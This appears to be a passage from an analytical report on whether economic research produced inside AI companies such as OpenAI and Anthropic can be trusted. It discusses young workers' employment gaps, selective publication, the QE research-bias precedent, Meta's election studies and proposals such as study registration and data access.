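Young workers fared worse. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving or losing jobs, and Richmond's unemployment table would probably miss that change.

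On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap has grown from 15% to 19% since the first version of the study in August 2025. That version became known for a 13% relative decline, which is not comparable with the 19% because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at individual firms.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not claim that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, they write that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Part of the gap also emerged before people widely used generative AI. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist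 with them.

European Central Bank economists Moder and Pommer (2026) reached a similar view in *AI and the US labour market*. They judged that AI had so far had a muted effect on total employment, but saw growing evidence that it was harming junior workers in highly exposed jobs. In their figures, reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, employment in occupations at high risk of substitution fell by more than 4% between 2019 and 2025, while employment in low-risk occupations grew by 13%. The period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot have caused all of the difference.

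OpenAI's general message that mass displacement has not happened therefore has good independent support. But none of the main numbers in its six studies is about young workers, the group with the most worrying outside evidence.

### What OpenAI said about jobs in 2026

OpenAI's public statements were more confident than its research. In May 2026 Altman said that earlier fears for entry-level office jobs had been "wrong". Three months later, the Stanford update showed that the gap for young workers in exposed occupations was still widening. This does not prove Altman mistaken, since the cause remains uncertain, but he was too quick to treat the question as settled.

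Chatterji spoke to central bankers at the ECB's annual forum in Portugal on 30 June. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*, he said jobs data contradicted the common fear that AI would put people out of work. According to The Standard's *OpenAI economist avers AI does not replace human labour*, he gave the example of software development, where the predicted collapse in jobs had not happened.

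This agrees with the independent studies on total employment up to that point. But it offers little information about beginners, and data on the present cannot refute a fear about the future. Chatterji was more careful elsewhere in the same appearance. The Star's *AI won't be substitute for human workers, OpenAI economist says* (2026) quotes him as wanting to give people useful advice "rather than being optimistic or pessimistic". He also argued that AI will not necessarily take over an exposed task, as "GPTs are GPTs" had said in 2023.

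He illustrated the point with a family story, which 杨 reported in *AI会带来失业？*. In 1985, Chatterji's father, also an economist, brought a personal computer into his office. It replaced the punched cards and mainframe he had used for calculations and made him more productive. The story leaves out the people who prepared punched cards for a living. Their nearest successors, data-entry keyers, are in the highest-risk group in the April study by Chatterji's own team.

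### Has the research drifted?

OpenAI's research topics did change. In 2023 its researchers asked which work was vulnerable to AI. In the last four months of 2025 its main publications were about how people used AI, what it could do and how much time it saved. Taken alone, those publications are consistent with the complaint that OpenAI had moved away from studying vulnerable jobs. The change also has an innocent explanation. In March 2023 ChatGPT was four months old and there was little usage to study, but by September 2025 it had 700 million weekly users.

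The April 2026 study returned to the older question, so any retreat from it was temporary. The Wired article may have prompted the study, but the usage data came from the second half of 2025 and the project could have begun before the article appeared.

The clearest evidence of advocacy is in the framing. OpenAI's announcements and customer reports repeatedly presented a change that could help or hurt workers as a benefit. The research papers were usually more careful than the material promoting them. This pattern appeared in September 2025 and continued through 2026. It is stronger evidence for the complaint that the team's work served promotional ends than for a claim that the findings were false.

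Readers cannot tell from the published record whether OpenAI finished a study and withheld it. The most obvious subject for such a study would be hiring. Johnston and colleagues matched Codex use to job titles at some client firms, which suggests that OpenAI could at least try to test whether firms that use its tools heavily hire fewer entry-level workers. None of the six studies does this. The economists may never have tried, they may lack the hiring records, or they may have an answer that the company has not released.

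## How far can economic research done inside an AI company be trusted?

Readers can check a single study from an AI company much as they would any other, by looking at its data and methods. The overall impression from a company's studies deserves less trust, because it also depends on the studies the company did not release.

### How sound papers can mislead

Suppose a company's economists finish 20 competent studies, ten favorable to AI and ten unfavorable. The company releases all ten favorable studies and two of the unfavorable ones. Readers see 12 papers, 83% of them favorable, although only half of the 20 studies were. Peer reviewers could check all 12 papers without finding a mistake.

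These numbers are only illustrative, but the arithmetic is general. If f is the share of findings that are favorable, and q is the share of the rest that the company releases, readers see a favorable share of

f / (f + (1 − f)q)

In the example, half of the company's findings are favorable (f = 0.5) and it releases a fifth of the unfavorable ones (q = 0.2), so 83% of its published findings are favorable. The published share would also be 83% if the true share were 83% and the company withheld nothing (q = 1), if the true share were 71% and it released half of its unfavorable findings, or if the true share were 33% and it released a tenth of them.

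The dispute over whether OpenAI published selectively is about q. Kwon's memo can be read as a rule against publishing bad news until there is a solution, which would lower q in the meantime. The complaint that OpenAI cut back its studies of vulnerable jobs is about f, which depends on the questions a team chooses.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that withholding bad news should fail. In a simple example, each seller has a certificate grading their product from 1 to 10, which they can hide but not forge. If buyers assume that a hidden grade is average, every seller with a better grade will show it. Buyers then realize that the remaining hidden grades are low, so the best of the remaining sellers show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show their grade. Buyers should therefore assume that any hidden grade is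 a 1.

The argument requires buyers to know that every seller has a certificate, but outsiders do not know which studies an AI company has done. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance the company has studied whether its product reduces hiring, that a good and a bad result are equally likely, and that the company publishes only a good one. A reader should at first put the chance that the company has a bad result at 20%. The company will be silent 80% of the time, usually because it did no study, so silence raises the reader's estimate only to 25%. If the reader knew the company had done the study, silence would raise the estimate to 100%.

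### What happened at central banks

Central banks offer a precedent that has been studied quantitatively. After the 2008 financial crisis, many bought large amounts of bonds to support the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE), and their own economists helped evaluate it. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of central bank economists with those of academics across 54 studies of how QE and similar policies affected output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area.

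All of the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. The average estimated peak gain in output was 1.57%. Estimates in papers written entirely by central bankers were about 0.7 percentage points higher than in papers with no central bank author, after adjustment for the country studied and the number and experience of authors. The gap was similar among papers in peer-reviewed journals, so weak research is an unlikely explanation.

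Fabo and colleagues also found that central bank authors who reported larger effects of QE on output later did better in their careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. At Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders were critical of QE, researchers tended to find smaller effects than academics did, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said managers always reviewed papers before release, and another 21% said managers often did.

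An economist who worries about being promoted may choose safer methods or conclusions, even if the worry is unfounded. According to Wired, OpenAI's economists worked under the executive in charge of lobbying. They could have felt similar pressure even if no one rejected a paper.

The direction of the gap is better established than its size, which is disputed. Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek repeated part of the analysis with methods that give extreme estimates less weight. They still found more favorable language in the central bank papers, but could no longer rule out that the two groups' estimates were equally large. Weale had a stake in the question, because he had sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee and produced one of the higher estimates. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied, in a paper also called *Fifty shades of QE*, that the extreme estimates came from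 credible papers that policymakers had used. They found that central bankers' estimates of the effect on output were higher across the whole range, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The comparison with AI companies has limits. Economists who believe in policy intervention may be more likely to join a central bank, which would produce a gap without any pressure from managers. The study also covers only released papers, so it doesn't measure how many the banks withheld. Fabo and colleagues mention one reported case of a blocked study, at the World Bank. According to The Economist, senior officials held up the study, which had passed internal review and linked aid payments to jumps in deposits in financial havens. The bank released it in February 2020.

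OpenAI also sells the product it studies, whereas central banks don't sell QE. But OpenAI's broad finding that mass job displacement has not happened agrees with outside research. The QE paper is evidence that institutions don't suppress every awkward finding, since three of its four authors had central bank posts and the European Central Bank published it in its working paper series.

### What economists gain and lose by joining

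AI companies have been recruiting economists quickly. In July 2026, Tiku reported in The Washington Post that Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent professors since May. Alexander Imas went to Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek went to Anthropic. All three are on leave from their universities, and all had already published work on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI.

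The case for such moves is that the companies have data and computing power that universities lack. Insiders can see changes in how people use AI as they happen, and they know the products well enough to interpret them. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organization studying AI's effect on workers, told Tiku she was confident the new recruits would push their employers to release more data. But she said the public would lose something if the recruits could not speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have people's trust.

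Brad Carson, a former university president, was blunter. He compared the economists' position to working on climate change at Exxon, where "they're not going to let you write whatever you want". Carson said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry had forbidden them to publish. This allegation is more specific than any in the retellings of Wired's article because it involves finished papers, but Carson would not name the companies. He also chairs a super PAC (a political spending group) that the AI company Anthropic backs.

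*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their papers to US employment records. It found that those who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, while their patents rose more than fivefold. This suggests that how openly an economist published at a university is a poor guide to what they will publish at a company. However, the study covered AI researchers rather than economists, and a fall in output does not show that companies blocked unfavorable results.

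Outside researchers are not entirely independent either. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big tech company, told Tiku that the prospect of a job can narrow what academics study and recommend. He said that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of working at Anthropic one day.

Even if an AI company were completely open about its usage data, the data would not answer the main question about jobs. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, policymakers asked Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, about the company's data. Mishkin had to explain that they could learn only part of what was happening from a worker's conversations with ChatGPT. She told Tiku that you can't tell from the data that an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, but you can tell by watching a company redesign its workflow to eliminate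 that worker. A call center employee, for example, might never have used ChatGPT before the employer installed an automated agent.

Mishkin also said that AI companies can focus so much on a future where AI automates everyone's work that they neglect other effects, such as worse jobs or employers using AI as permission to restructure. Tiku gives no reason for Mishkin's departure in May, so it should not count as another resignation over publishing.

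### When bad news is good for the company

Anthropic presents itself as more willing to discuss harm. Tiku quoted a promise by Jack Clark, and the full context is in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Clark said that the technology industry had usually told only optimistic stories about its products, and that Anthropic tried to tell the whole story, including the negatives. (The hosts gave the recording date as 17 June, but Tiku dates the interview to May.)

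In an interview, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, described a company report from March that found somewhat weaker job-finding rates among young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. He and the hosts also discussed other possible causes, including remote work and the hiring boom of 2021. McCrory said the labor market as a whole was reasonably healthy, and he sounded less alarmed than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has warned about entry-level jobs.

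But a company can profit from warnings. Claiming that AI will soon replace office workers implies that the product is powerful, which may appeal to investors and to employers hoping to cut costs. Alarm can also build support for rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation in its own favor. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's politics rather than its economic research, and as a technology investor he had interests of his own. Still, the formula applies to Anthropic too, if "favorable" means favorable to the company's interests and not necessarily cheerful.

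Anthropic's optimistic numbers need checking as well. McCrory said AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth over the next decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. His team estimated how much time Claude, Anthropic's AI model, saves on each kind of task and added up the savings across the economy. The result depends on those estimates and on the assumption that today's uses will spread through the economy within ten years.

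### Would registering studies help?

A public register of studies would fix the weak point in the disclosure argument. If economists had to list each study's question, data and method before seeing the results, readers would know which results were never published, and a missing result would be a bad sign. But registration would not make a company study awkward questions, and its economists could look at the data privately first and register only the studies that seemed likely to turn out well.

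Registering a study in advance also does not stop a company from changing its product partway through. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments. In one preregistered experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed.

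In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the paper on the experiment had not reported them. Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Much of the usual feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from emergency measures. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and covered somewhat different periods, so one figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other. OpenAI also changes its models often, so a registered study of ChatGPT would need a dated list of those changes.

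### Would a right to publish help?

Fortune (2020) reported that the academics on Meta's project would take no money from the company and would not need its approval to publish. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, spent more than 500 hours observing the project. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics controlled the design, interpretation and wording of the papers, but Meta kept the raw data, could object on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features to test.

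Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and had told Wagner that those experiments were probably the least likely to show large effects. As a result, the first headlines were favorable to Facebook. Wagner acknowledged an innocent explanation, that the experiments were the quickest to analyze. In the formula's terms, the right to publish protected q, but Meta still influenced f and which results the public saw first.

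OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, a program for outside economists announced on 8 June 2026, gives the company more control than Meta had. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's request for proposals (OpenAI, 2026) with those of the Meta project, as described by Wagner and in a Tech Policy Press primer.

| | Meta's 2020 election studies | OpenAI's Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the researchers? | Two academic leaders, who chose 15 colleagues | OpenAI |
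| Who picks the questions? | The academics, within limits set by Meta | Researchers propose, and OpenAI selects partly by its own priorities |
| Does the company pay them? | No, but it paid for the studies | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant |
| What data do they get? | No raw data, but they could check code | Approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement |
| When does the company see results? | Its researchers worked on the studies, but executives were to wait until shortly before publication | During the project |
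| What does it review before publication? | Privacy and legal compliance | Accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context" |

Most of OpenAI's review is reasonable, but "appropriate context" could mean anything from an extra footnote to a softer conclusion. OpenAI promises researchers independence in design and analysis, yet requires them to coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". It does not say how long the review may take, who settles a disagreement, or whether the company can refuse permission. A researcher could also meet the stated minimum of one written output with an unpublished memo. OpenAI calls these terms preliminary, so the contracts researchers sign may protect them better.

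The Exchange has real strengths. OpenAI invited proposals on sensitive topics, including displacement, hiring, market concentration and who is not benefiting from AI. Its page of research collaborators names the people behind 14 projects in the first group, including Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley, who has written about the difficulty of replicating economic findings. The list works as a partial register because outsiders can notice if a project never produces a paper.

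A workable rule for OpenAI's own staff might let the company check a paper for errors and confidential information within a fixed time, but not block it because of its conclusion. Brundage found OpenAI's publishing constraints excessive, but even he accepted that a company needs some. Informal pressure would be harder to prevent. Fortune (2024) recalled that Sam Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. If a board member can be rebuked over a paper, a junior economist may hesitate to publish unwelcome findings even when the rules allow it.

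### Would opening the data help?

Access to data lets outsiders study questions that a company has avoided. A separate dataset, for example, allowed Bagchi and colleagues to challenge the Facebook result. In October 2026, OpenAI published *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* with downloadable data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can track changes over time and match them to other economic indicators without asking OpenAI to approve a project. However, the data describe how consumers use ChatGPT for work, so they do not show what employers do after adopting AI, the gap that Mishkin described.

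A company can also stop sharing data. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Facebook dataset they used had not been updated since 2022. CITAP, a research center at the University of North Carolina, argued in *The 2020 election on Facebook*, its commentary on the Meta studies, that researchers need regular access without an "elaborately negotiated invitation". Clark went further than most executives in the June interview, saying that the people building AI should not be the only ones who decide what the public learns about it, and that the law should eventually require disclosure.

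The most useful data would show which companies use AI heavily and what then happens to their hiring. AI companies have the usage records, while governments and payroll firms have the employment records. The US Census Bureau already lets approved researchers link confidential employment records to other sources, as Akcigit and colleagues did, and reviews their results to protect confidentiality. If AI companies supplied customer records under a similar arrangement, economists could study the effect on jobs without needing the companies' approval to publish.
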